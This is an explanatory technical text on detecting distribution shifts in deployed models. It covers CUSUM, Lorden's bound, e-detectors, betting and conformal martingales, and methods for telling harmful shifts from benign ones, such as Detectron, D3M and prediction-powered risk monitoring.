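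Across all batch sizes, the three tests at the 5% level raised only 37 alarms in 4,500 simulated tests, where 225 would be expected. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the tables give identical results with and without it. The tables also list the corrected level as about 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Perhaps the program used the same threshold in both cases. The simulation is good evidence against a fixed PSI threshold for small batches, but it does not show how often a correctly calibrated 5% test raises an alarm.

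Singh also raised the ages in the table gradually over ten days. With a final shift of 5 years, the KS tests raised an alarm on 30% of the days with drift, and the first alarm came after 7.4 days on average. With a final shift of 20 years, they raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, and the first came after 2.0 days on average. MMD with its default kernel never detected even the largest shift, perhaps because columns with larger numbers dominated the distances.

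### Average run length and detection delay

For a continuous monitor, average run length and detection delay replace the significance level and power. The *average run length* (ARL) is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing changes. The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. A 5% test on batches of 100 images has an ARL of 20 batches, or 2,000 images. An ARL of 10,000 images requires a 1% level.

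The delay depends on when the change occurs and on the data before it. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) measured a monitor by its *worst-case delay*, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable earlier data. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, his theory was the first to minimise this delay for a given ARL. Pollak's milder measure also assumes the least favourable moment, but averages over all earlier data that did not trigger an alarm.

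Because the ARL is a mean, it can be long even when the risk of an early false alarm is high. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that tosses a coin at the first observation, then raises an alarm at once if it lands heads and at the seventh observation if it lands tails. Its ARL is 4, but half of its false alarms come at the first observation.

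This kind of early risk can be deliberate. Ramdas compares two monitors for Gaussian data, both with an ARL of 100 and both judging each observation separately. The first always tests at a level of 1%. The second tests the first observation at 10% and later ones slightly more strictly than 1%. If the mean is one standard deviation too high from the start, the second monitor has a 39% chance of detecting this at the first observation, compared with 9% for the first monitor, but its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. The second monitor might suit a system that is most likely to fail right after installation.

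### What a window holds just after a change

Many monitors test a sliding window of the most recent inputs. Just after a change, a long window still holds mostly old data. Suppose the share of sevens at the sorting centre jumps from 10% to 50%, and 50 images have arrived since. A window of 1,000 images then contains about 95 sevens from the 950 older images and 25 from the new ones, for a total of 120, which is only 2.1 standard deviations above the usual 100. A window of 50 images contains about 25 sevens, which is 9.4 standard deviations above the usual 5.

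A short window is weak against small shifts, however, because those need large batches. The next table shows how this trade-off affects the delay. It assumes a monitor that averages one Gaussian number over separate, consecutive batches and knows the normal mean and standard deviation. The significance level of each test is set to give an ARL of 10,000 observations, and the change can come at any point within a batch. The average delays, in observations, are:

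| Batch size | Shift of 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 155 | 1,430 |
| 50 | 43 | 67 | 416 |
| 200 | 129 | 158 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 542 | 584 | 710 |

No batch size is best for all three shifts. A batch of 10 detects the largest shift fastest but takes more than five times as long as a batch of 200 to detect the smallest. A batch of 1,000 takes about 540 observations to detect even the largest shift, mostly because the test can't run until the batch is full. As Shin and colleagues point out, the best window length depends on the size of the shift, which operators don't know in advance.

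### CUSUM

The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, needs no fixed window. It requires the old distribution p and the new distribution q, and it updates a running total W with each observation x:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(q(x_t)/p(x_t))), starting from W₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. The logarithm is positive when an observation is more likely under the new distribution than under the old, and negative when it is less likely.

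To detect a jump in sevens from 10% to 50%, the algorithm adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the total for each seven and subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for any other digit. If the images are a seven, a four and two more sevens, the total goes from 0 to 1.61, 1.02, 2.63 and 4.24. In ordinary mail, the average change per image is 0.1 × 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.59 = −0.37, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the jump, the average is +0.51 and the total climbs. The average changes sign in this way for any two different distributions, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this change as the basis for such algorithms.

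The floor at zero keeps old data from delaying the alarm. Without it, 10,000 ordinary images would bring the total down to about −3,700, and thousands of sevens would have to arrive before it became positive again. With the floor, W is always the strongest evidence for a change from any starting point up to now, so the window length adapts at every step.

### Lorden's bound

After a change, the average contribution per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old:

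D(q‖p) = average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over observations from q

Lorden proved that, for a large ARL, no monitor can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

ln(ARL) / D(q‖p)

and that CUSUM approaches this limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive explanation. Each new observation supplies D(q‖p) *nats* of evidence on average (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), and the monitor needs ln(ARL) nats before it can raise an alarm. For the jump in sevens and an ARL of 10,000, the requirement is 9.21 nats at 0.51 nats per image, so about 18 images.

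When the mean of a Gaussian shifts by Δ standard deviations, the divergence is Δ²/2, so the inverse-square rule applies to delays as well as to batch sizes. For an ARL of 10,000, the formula gives a delay of about 18 observations for a shift of one standard deviation, 74 for half a standard deviation and 460 for a fifth. Raising the ARL tenfold adds only 2.3 nats, or about 5 more observations for a shift of one standard deviation.

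These figures are approximations for a very large ARL, and 10,000 is not large enough when the shift is small. For Gaussian data, a standard approximation that corrects for the finite ARL gives a more accurate delay for CUSUM:

| Shift in standard deviations | Divergence in nats | ln(ARL)/divergence | CUSUM, corrected | Best batch size in the table above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 15 | 21 |
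| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 49 | 67 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 460 | 217 | 275 |

For the smallest shift, the simple formula overestimates by a factor of two. Misleading evidence for such a shift takes hundreds of observations to build up by chance, so 10,000 observations offer few separate opportunities for a false alarm. A threshold of about 5.1 nats is therefore enough. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that a threshold of ln(ARL), here 9.21, is always sufficient. For this shift, however, that threshold would produce an ARL of about 630,000 and nearly double the delay.

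According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at every ARL, not just in the limit. The batch tests in the table come fairly close, but only if the batch size suits the shift. For an ARL of 100 and a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM takes about 6 observations, compared with 10.8 for the monitor that tests each observation separately at the 1% level.

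### When the distributions are unknown

The bound and the optimality of CUSUM assume that both distributions are known, but operators rarely know the new one. A CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 890 observations to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, because its total still falls on average after the change. One designed for the smaller shift takes 217. The opposite mistake adds less delay. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 29 observations, compared with 15 for one designed for that shift. Designing for the smallest shift that matters is therefore safer.

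Errors in the estimate of the old distribution lead to more false alarms, because a monitor that accumulates evidence also accumulates any constant error in that estimate. With a reference sample of 100 inputs, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.1 standard deviations. If it is too low by that amount, the CUSUM designed for a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation has an ARL of about 700 instead of 10,000. With 10,000 reference inputs, the typical error is 0.01 standard deviations, but an underestimate of that size still reduces the ARL to about 7,100.

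### Testing by betting

*Testing by betting* gives false-alarm guarantees without a full description of either distribution. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if nothing has changed. In that case, no strategy can increase the bettor's expected wealth, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

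In the example of the sevens, a bettor could multiply their wealth by 5 for each seven and by 5/9 for every other digit. In ordinary mail, the average factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. These factors are the ratios q(x)/p(x) whose logarithms CUSUM adds up.

The bettor need not know the distributions exactly. Suppose the monitored number x lies between 0 and 1, and its normal mean is at most μ. A bettor who multiplies their wealth by

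1 + λ(x − μ)

with λ between 0 and 1/μ can't profit on average before a change, whatever the shape of the distribution. The observations don't even have to be independent, provided that the expected value of each one, given the earlier ones, is at most μ. The bettor can also change λ at any time, as long as they choose it before seeing the next observation.

A single bettor is not enough for monitoring because the time of the change is unknown. Someone who had bet on more sevens during 100 ordinary images would have about 10⁻¹⁶ units left and could hardly recover. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new bettor with one unit at every observation. If L_t is the factor at observation t, the total wealth of all bettors follows the rule

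M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) · L_t, starting from M₀ = 0

This total is an *e-detector*, a non-negative quantity M that, as long as nothing has changed, has an average at any stopping time no greater than the average stopping time. (A stopping time is a moment chosen using only the data so far.) The total wealth satisfies this condition because one unit is added at each observation and the bets add nothing on average. The largest individual fortune is also an e-detector, and if each bet multiplies wealth by q(x)/p(x), its logarithm is essentially the CUSUM total.

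If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/a, its ARL is at least 1/a. This is because M is at least 1/a at the alarm, and its average value at that point is at most the average time until the alarm, which is the ARL. To guarantee an ARL of at least 10,000, the threshold can be set to 10,000 without simulations or a large archive. The guarantee holds for any fixed sample size, but the true ARL can be much higher than this lower bound, which makes detection slower than necessary.

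Shin and colleagues tried this on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's score differences from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the team's average had been at most −1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, the monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

E-detectors also limit early false alarms. Ramdas shows that with a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. With a threshold of 10,000, it is at most 1% in the first 100 observations. The coin-tossing monitor with an ARL of 4 violates this limit because its probability of an alarm at the first observation is 1/2, which exceeds 1/4.

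Shin and colleagues suggest comparing a live stream with reference data in this way using a betting test for two parallel streams that should have the same distribution. Each new input must be paired with a fresh reference input, so an archive of 10,000 reference inputs would run out after 10,000 observations.

### Conformal test martingales

A *conformal test martingale* bases its fair bets on ranks instead. The monitor gives each observation a strangeness score, such as its distance from the centre of the reference data. It then computes p, the share of scores so far that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, apart from rounding, and is independent of earlier shares. For example, a bettor who expects stranger observations can multiply their wealth by 1.5 − p, a factor that averages 1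 without a change and exceeds 1 when p is below one half.

Shin and colleagues treat such martingales as a special case of their framework. The bettor may look only at the ranks, but a threshold of 1/a still guarantees an ARL of at least 1/a. The old distribution can remain unknown, though operators normally have to choose the score in advance.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, also discuss a weighted version by Prinster and colleagues (2025), which can adapt the null hypothesis (the description of what counts as normal) during monitoring. The method Zhou and colleagues propose keeps the null hypothesis fixed and adapts the kind of shift it tests for.

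All these rank-based methods need exchangeable data, at least after weighting. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, because users react to earlier answers and tools feed results back into later prompts. She recommends treating whole interactions as a dependent process and monitoring a score for each completed interaction. This makes the false-alarm calculation harder, since the score's normal behaviour may depend on earlier interactions.

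### Learning what to test during monitoring

The method of Zhou and colleagues is for streams of text or images, where operators can hardly list all possible shifts beforehand. At each step, the bettor does the following:

1. It uses the earlier observations to estimate when a change might have occurred.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish the observations before that point from those after it.
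3. It bets that the next observation will look like those after the change.

Here f_t is the classifier's score and Z₁, …, Z_m are the *calibration set*, a small reference sample. The total wealth follows the rule

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) · (1 + λ · [f_t(X_t) − average of f_t(Z_i) over the calibration set])

with λ = 0.5 in the experiments. If the classifier has merely learned chance patterns, the next observation should score no higher on average than the calibration set, and the bettor gains nothing. Every observation serves first as test data and then as training data. A classifier two-sample test has to split its batch for these two purposes, but here the order in time does the work of the split.

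The game would be exactly fair if the bettor could subtract the true average score under the old distribution, but the calibration set only gives an estimate of it. Zhou and colleagues therefore prove only that the ARL is at least 1/a in the limit as the calibration set grows. The proof assumes independent observations, a calibration set that has no influence on the classifier, bounded scores and classifiers of limited complexity. It gives no rate of convergence, so it does not guarantee this bound for a calibration set of 30.

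The evidence for sets of 30 comes from simulations of 2,000 unchanged streams per setting, with calibration sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 and target ARLs of up to 10,000. The measured ARL was above the target in nearly every setting, but not with a set of 10 and a target of 10,000. At a target of 300, false alarms with a set of 30 came at about the same times as with the true average.

In that last comparison, every stream had its own calibration set, whereas a hospital has only one. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.22. The average of 30 scores then typically differs from the true mean by 0.04. If it is too low by this much, a bettor with λ = 0.5 gains an average of 2% per observation even if nothing has changed, and their average wealth grows about sevenfold in 100 observations. Hospitals whose calibration average is too high would get fewer false alarms than planned. The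 false alarm rate can therefore be acceptable on average over many calibration sets but too high for a particular hospital.

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of stream, always with a calibration set of 30:

| Stream | Shift | Observations before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | 50 and 300 |
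| Photographs of seabirds | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | 50 and 300 |
| Photographs of seabirds | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | 50 and 300 |
| Edits to AI-drafted clinical notes | The supplier updates the drafting model | 100 and 150 |

The researchers created the first three shifts by changing how they sampled the data. The fourth was a real shift at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts notes of medical visits and clinicians then correct them. The streams contained differences between drafts and corrected notes in the rheumatology department from the 60 days before and after an update in February 2026.

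One bettor trained its classifier on embeddings. Another used a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents each embedding with a few active features. A third used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to describe the observations in key phrases and turn the phrases whose frequency had changed into yes/no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. Its classifier used the answers as input. An ensemble averaged the total wealth of the embedding and language-model bettors. The average of two e-detectors is still an e-detector, and if one fails completely, the ensemble still raises an alarm once the other reaches twice the threshold.

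For comparison, the researchers ran conformal test martingales with fixed scores. One score measured distance from the centre of the reference data. Others measured similarity to a written description of either the true shift or an unrelated one. An "oracle" score used the true average difference between old and new embeddings, so its delay was a benchmark that a real monitor could not be expected to match.

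Zhou and colleagues plot the delays against the target ARL. On the reviews, the language-model bettor was the fastest apart from the oracle, and only slightly slower than it, with the ensemble next. On both sets of bird photographs, the ensemble was fastest and the language-model bettor second. For white crowns, all the adaptive bettors were much faster than the fixed monitors, but for yellow bills, the fixed monitor with the right description was about as fast as the embedding bettor. On the clinical notes, the ensemble and the embedding bettor were fastest, and every adaptive bettor was much faster than the fixed monitors.

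On the reviews, the fixed monitor was slow to detect the shift, even though it was given a correct description of the shift (ambiance) in advance. The direction between the two written descriptions in the embedding space apparently did not match the direction in which the real reviews had moved.

These rankings have several limitations. A stream without an alarm counted as a delay of 300 observations, or 150 for the clinical notes, so the averages understate how slow the worst monitors were. The fixed monitors had to split the 30 calibration observations, using 15 to define the score and 15 to start the ranking. The change came after only 50 or 100 observations, so the results do not show how the method performs after months without a change. The language-model bettor and the ensemble had only 30 runs per setting, while the other monitors had 100.

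These experiments examined false alarms less than delays. On unchanged streams of reviews and bird photographs, the monitors without a language model met their ARL targets. The researchers did not run the language-model bettor on such streams. They argue that the same guarantee applies because the language model only chooses features from past data. The guarantee requires the model to answer its questions consistently. If its supplier replaces it without notice, the answers can change even if the stream does not.

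The language-model bettor is also more expensive. Median model fees were $2.26 for a review stream of 350 observations and $13.59 for a clinical-note stream of 250. Across all settings, the median processing time was 27 minutes per stream. However, operators can see from the learned questions what has changed. The monitors detected a real shift in the clinical notes, but it was an improvement. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60% after the update. Many of the rheumatologists also reported that the new drafts were better structured and more precise about medication.

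## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

An alarm can be correct even when there is nothing to repair, as with the improved clinical notes. Whether the inputs have changed and whether the system now does worse are separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

| | Error rate about the same | Error rate higher |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unchanged | Ordinary mail arrives at the sorting centre | The postal service redraws its districts, so the same images need different answers |
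| Inputs changed | Photographs show familiar objects from behind, and the classifier still recognises them | Half of the digits are suddenly sevens, which the classifier often misreads |

A test on inputs can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns.

A *harmful shift* raises the system's error rate, or another measure of loss, by more than a stated tolerance, which the operators choose. Any other shift is *benign*. The flood of sevens raises the sorting centre's error rate from 1.9% to 5.5%, which is harmful if the operators tolerate an increase of two percentage points and benign if they tolerate five.

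The images in the table come from COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used angles from 0° to 175° as reference data and angles from 180° to 355° as the new data. Their tests clearly detected a shift, and detected none when the researchers mixed all angles at random. But the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old ones, so its operators could have left it running.

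The shift between the standard MNIST training and test sets, which involves slanted sixes, is another benign one. The difference is statistically significant, but Rabanser and colleagues' check for harm classified it as harmless.

Two shifts of the same kind and size can also have opposite effects. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes, tuned to a stream with 25% positive cases. By their formula, it misses 33% of the positive cases and misclassifies 6% of the negative ones, so its error rate is 12.7%. The error rate rises to 18.0% if the share of positive cases rises 20 points to 45%, and falls to 7.4% if the share falls 20 points to 5%.

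### Large batches and trivial differences

Larger batches make a test more likely to raise an alarm over a harmless shift. Suppose the share of sevens at the sorting centre rises from 10% to 10.1%. The error rate then rises from 1.900% to 1.909%, which is one extra mistake in about 11,000 images. With a batch of about 560,000 images, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the change in the share of sevens. With 10 million images, an alarm is practically certain.

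No real stream matches its reference sample exactly, so a service with enough traffic will get an alarm from almost every batch. A stricter significance level only raises the amount of traffic at which this happens. In Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark, KS tests on soft outputs detected the weakest rotations, displacements and zooms in 30% of runs with 100 images and in 93% with 10,000. These shifts reduced the classifier's accuracy equally in both cases, since only the batch size differed.

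### Labelling the most unusual inputs

To find out whether a detected shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling a few well-chosen inputs:

1. Train a domain classifier to distinguish the batch from the reference sample.
2. Select the inputs that it assigns to the batch most confidently.
3. Ask an expert for the correct labels of these inputs.
4. Compare the deployed model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on reference data.

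Operators treat the shift as harmful if accuracy drops by more than they accept. In the experiments, a good estimate of accuracy on the new data required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were inputs, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000.

The researchers call this a heuristic and concede that access to correct labels is a strong assumption. The result is also biased, because the most unusual inputs do not represent the whole batch. If 1% of the mail passes through a broken scanner and the classifier gets all of it wrong, the measured accuracy might be near zero even though the overall error rate has risen by only about one percentage point. Using few labels also adds noise. With 50 labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so the check can detect a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one. And because the check runs only after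 a test on inputs raises an alarm, it misses concept shifts that leave the inputs unchanged.

### Testing for a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas replace the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The *risk* of a model is its average loss, for example the share of its answers that are wrong. With R_ref for the risk on reference data, R_live for the risk in deployment and ε for the tolerance, they test

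H₀: R_live ≤ R_ref + ε  against  H_A: R_live > R_ref + ε

The monitor computes an upper confidence bound U for the reference risk from labelled reference data. It also computes a lower confidence bound L for the live risk and updates it with every labelled observation. The lower bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which means that all of them hold at once with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when

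L > U + ε

As long as both kinds of bound hold, an alarm means that the risk has risen beyond the tolerance. If U and the confidence sequence each fail with a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee requires independent observations and a loss with a fixed maximum, but it holds for any kind of shift. Since the test uses labels, it can also detect a concept shift.

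The margins make the monitor less likely to raise an alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled reference points, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured reference risk. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound for the live risk had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured reference risk to trigger an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a small neural network on artificially corrupted MNIST digits, with a tolerance of 10%. Only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the corruptions they illustrate. They also used photographs with three densities of fog to monitor a model that outputs a set of candidate labels, and counted an error whenever the set did not include the correct label. Only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

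A test that uses labels still can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones if its null hypothesis is that nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with conformal test martingales whose strangeness scores depended on the correct labels. In a simulated two-class stream, a slow, harmless rise in positive cases from 10% to 45% and a slow, harmful rise from 50% to 85% produced similar curves. When a harmful shift was present from the first observation, the martingales did not detect it, because nothing changed while they were running.

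Risk tracking can also be slow to detect late changes. For a stream that drifts, the test monitors the *running risk*, the average risk since monitoring began. Suppose the error rate rises by ten points after 10,000 good observations, and the tolerance is five points. The running risk exceeds the tolerance only after another 10,000 observations, and the alarm comes later still. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation, much as an e-detector starts new bettors. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test.

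### Classifiers trained to disagree

If labels arrive too late or not at all, a monitor can use disagreement between models instead. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents *Detectron*, a method that trains new classifiers of the same type as the deployed one. Each must classify the training data correctly while disagreeing with the deployed classifier as often as possible on the batch. Disagreement is hard to achieve when the training data determine the answers for the batch. If it is easy, other classifiers fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the batch, so there is little reason to trust the deployed one there.

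Suppose there are N classes, the deployed classifier assigns class f(x) to a batch input x, and the new classifier gives each class c a probability of ŷ_c. The loss for failing to disagree is

−(1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} ln ŷ_c

The disagreement loss is lowest when the new classifier gives no probability to f(x), the deployed classifier's prediction, and spreads all of it evenly over the other classes. The program adds this loss to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the batch size. With this weight, contradicting the deployed classifier on the entire batch reduces the total loss by less than getting one more training example right.

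Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the batch inputs where all earlier ones still agreed with the deployed classifier. The statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees with it. To set the threshold, the program repeats the procedure on 100 samples of unseen reference data, each of size m like the batch, and takes the 95th percentile of the results. This comparison is needed because, with enough training, the new classifiers learn to disagree on any inputs. A variant averages the predictions of all the classifiers and tests the *entropy* of the average, which is high when probability is spread over many classes.

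Ginsberg and colleagues tried Detectron on photographs collected in imitation of CIFAR-10, on tissue images from different hospitals, and on records of heart patients from different health systems. At a significance level of 5%, the tests detected the following shares of shifted batches:

| Test | Photographs, batch of 10 | 50 | Tissue images, batch of 10 | 50 | Heart records, batch of 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
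| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Tests on classifier outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Learned deep kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |

These are high detection rates for such small batches. However, all three shifts were harmful, and the null hypothesis was that nothing had changed. The results show that Detectron is a powerful shift detector, but they don't show whether it also flags benign shifts.

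Detectron can also miss harmful shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that this may happen if the model comes from an "underspecified function class". For example, suppose a model can only separate two classes with a straight line, but the true boundary is straight within the reference data and curves beyond it. All lines that fit the reference data well give nearly the same wrong answers in the new region, so the new classifiers cannot disagree and the monitor raises no alarm.

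A neural network cannot learn directly from a count of disagreements, so Detectron uses the smooth loss above instead. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines whether minimising such substitutes maximises disagreement, and proposes a different one. The new loss is equivalent to Detectron's when there are only two classes, so the paper tests it on heart records with five levels of disease severity.

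Detectron also needs the training data and a new round of training for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid both in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* with a method called D3M. Their model learns a probability distribution for the outputs of its last layer instead of fixed values. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, measures how often each set differs from the model's usual answers, and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with rates from reference samples of the same size.

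With batches of 50, D3M detected 74% of the shifts in the photographs, 99% in the tissue images and 69% in the heart records. The heart result had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues consider D3M competitive with Detectron, but the comparison seems to give D3M an advantage. They ran D3M at a significance level of 10%, while their figures for Detectron and the other methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%.

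Their more useful experiment includes a benign shift. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. Next, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to data with growing shares of patients of other ages. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and every other method detected the shift. This is some evidence that disagreement can distinguish harmful from benign shifts, though it comes from one hospital dataset and one prediction task.

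### Predicting the model's errors

Another substitute for labels is a second model that predicts where the first one makes mistakes. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to identify difficult inputs, not produce the correct answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines such an *error predictor* with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking.

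They don't rely on the exact size of the predicted errors. Instead, they use labelled reference data to choose a threshold for the true error and another for the predicted error. An input is flagged if its predicted error exceeds the threshold. The thresholds should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. In deployment, the monitor uses the relation

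share of large errors ≥ share of flagged inputs − share of false flags

Without labels, the monitor can count flagged inputs but not false flags. Amoukou and colleagues therefore assume that the proportion of all inputs that are falsely flagged, averaged over the deployment so far, is no higher than in the reference data. If this assumption holds, the monitor has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as risk tracking with labels.

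For example, suppose the error predictor flags 20 of every 1,000 reference images at the sorting centre, and the classifier read four of these correctly. If it later flags 60 of every 1,000 images, the monitor subtracts the four false flags and calculates that there are at least 56 mistakes, ignoring sampling error. But a new scanner might produce slightly blurred images that the classifier still reads correctly. If 44 of the 60 flags are false, the number of flagged mistakes is still 16, so the alarm is false.

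Amoukou and colleagues tested their method on four tabular datasets, creating shifts by leaving certain groups out of the training data and reintroducing them later. The method had a power of 83%, and 11% of its discoveries were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors gave a power of 67%, with 41% false discoveries. The error predictors explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the true errors, so good rankings seem to matter more than exact predictions.

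These figures depend on the definition of harm. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the two methods had different targets. Of 7,273 artificial shifts, 2,971 were harmful according to the test for large errors, but only 1,218 according to the test for the average error.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. The researchers trained models to predict whether people in one US state earned more than $50,000 in 2014, then applied them to other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false discoveries. On average, its alarms came about 430 observations after the change. The tolerance in this experiment was zero, so some of the missed shifts may have done little harm.

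### What label-free detection has to assume

These results show that a monitor can detect some harmful shifts without labels. But disagreement and predicted errors depend only on the inputs, so neither can reveal a pure concept shift such as the redrawn postal districts. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore limit their claim to covariate shift.

Even under pure covariate shift, new inputs may fall where the reference sample has no examples. The correct answers there are unknown, so a label-free monitor has to assume that the model's mistakes come with a visible signal, such as disagreement between models or a high predicted error.

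The assumption fails when the model and the error predictor are wrong about the same inputs. Suppose the sorting centre starts to receive foreign mail in which people write ones with a long upstroke, and the classifier confidently reads them as sevens. The error predictor has learned from the reference data that blurred images cause mistakes and sharp ones rarely do. The foreign digits are sharp, so it flags no more images than before. If one image in ten is such a digit, the monitor raises no alarm even though the error rate has risen by about ten percentage points.

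Amoukou and colleagues' assumption about false flags holds here because the share of false flags has not risen, so the false-alarm guarantee remains valid. But the assumption does not ensure that the harm is detected. Detection requires the error predictor to flag enough of the new mistakes, which the operators cannot check without labels from the new stream.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

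A small random sample of labels removes much of this uncertainty. Suppose a classifier normally misclassifies 2% of images. An expert labels 100 randomly chosen images from the batch, and the operators raise an alarm if the classifier got five or more wrong. The false-alarm probability is 5.1%, and if the error rate has risen to 7%, the power is 84%. The check works for any kind of shift, including the redrawn districts and the foreign ones. Detecting smaller increases takes more labels, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of the increase.

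*Prediction-powered risk monitoring* uses predictions to get more out of each label. In this method, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have another model generate synthetic labels for the whole stream and use the true labels to correct its mistakes. Their estimate of the risk at each step is

η · (average synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs) + (average true loss on labelled inputs) − η · (average synthetic loss on labelled inputs)

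The synthetic loss compares the deployed model's answer with the synthetic label, and η sets how much weight the synthetic labels get. If the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, the two synthetic terms cancel out on average, so the estimate is correct on average even if the synthetic labels are very inaccurate. The method then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to these estimates.

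Good synthetic labels reduce the random variation of the estimate. With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs per step and the best choice of η, the variance falls by a factor of

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the true and the synthetic loss. Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In that case, a correlation of 0.5 is worth about 30% more labels, and a correlation of 0.9 is worth about four times as many. If the labelling model shares the deployed model's blind spot, the correlation falls and the alarm comes later, but the true labels still reveal the mistakes.

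The deployed model can even label its own inputs, but a synthetic loss that only counts wrong answers would then always be zero, because the model's answers would match its own labels. For this version, Zhang and colleagues used a squared loss that also depends on the model's confidence.

They compared three monitors on photographs with gradually increasing noise. The running risk passed its limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and colleagues (2025) raised no alarm during the experiment, although the risk went well past the limit.

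In another experiment, a small language model answered questions from several public benchmarks, and the questions became harder at step 200. The running risk passed its limit at step 280. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone, so the synthetic labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220. The alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1.

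The researchers allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and lowering it would lengthen these delays. Each step contained 16 questions, so the language model answered about 3,500 questions in the 220 steps between the limit and the alarm.

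## Whether an alarm can pause an agent in time

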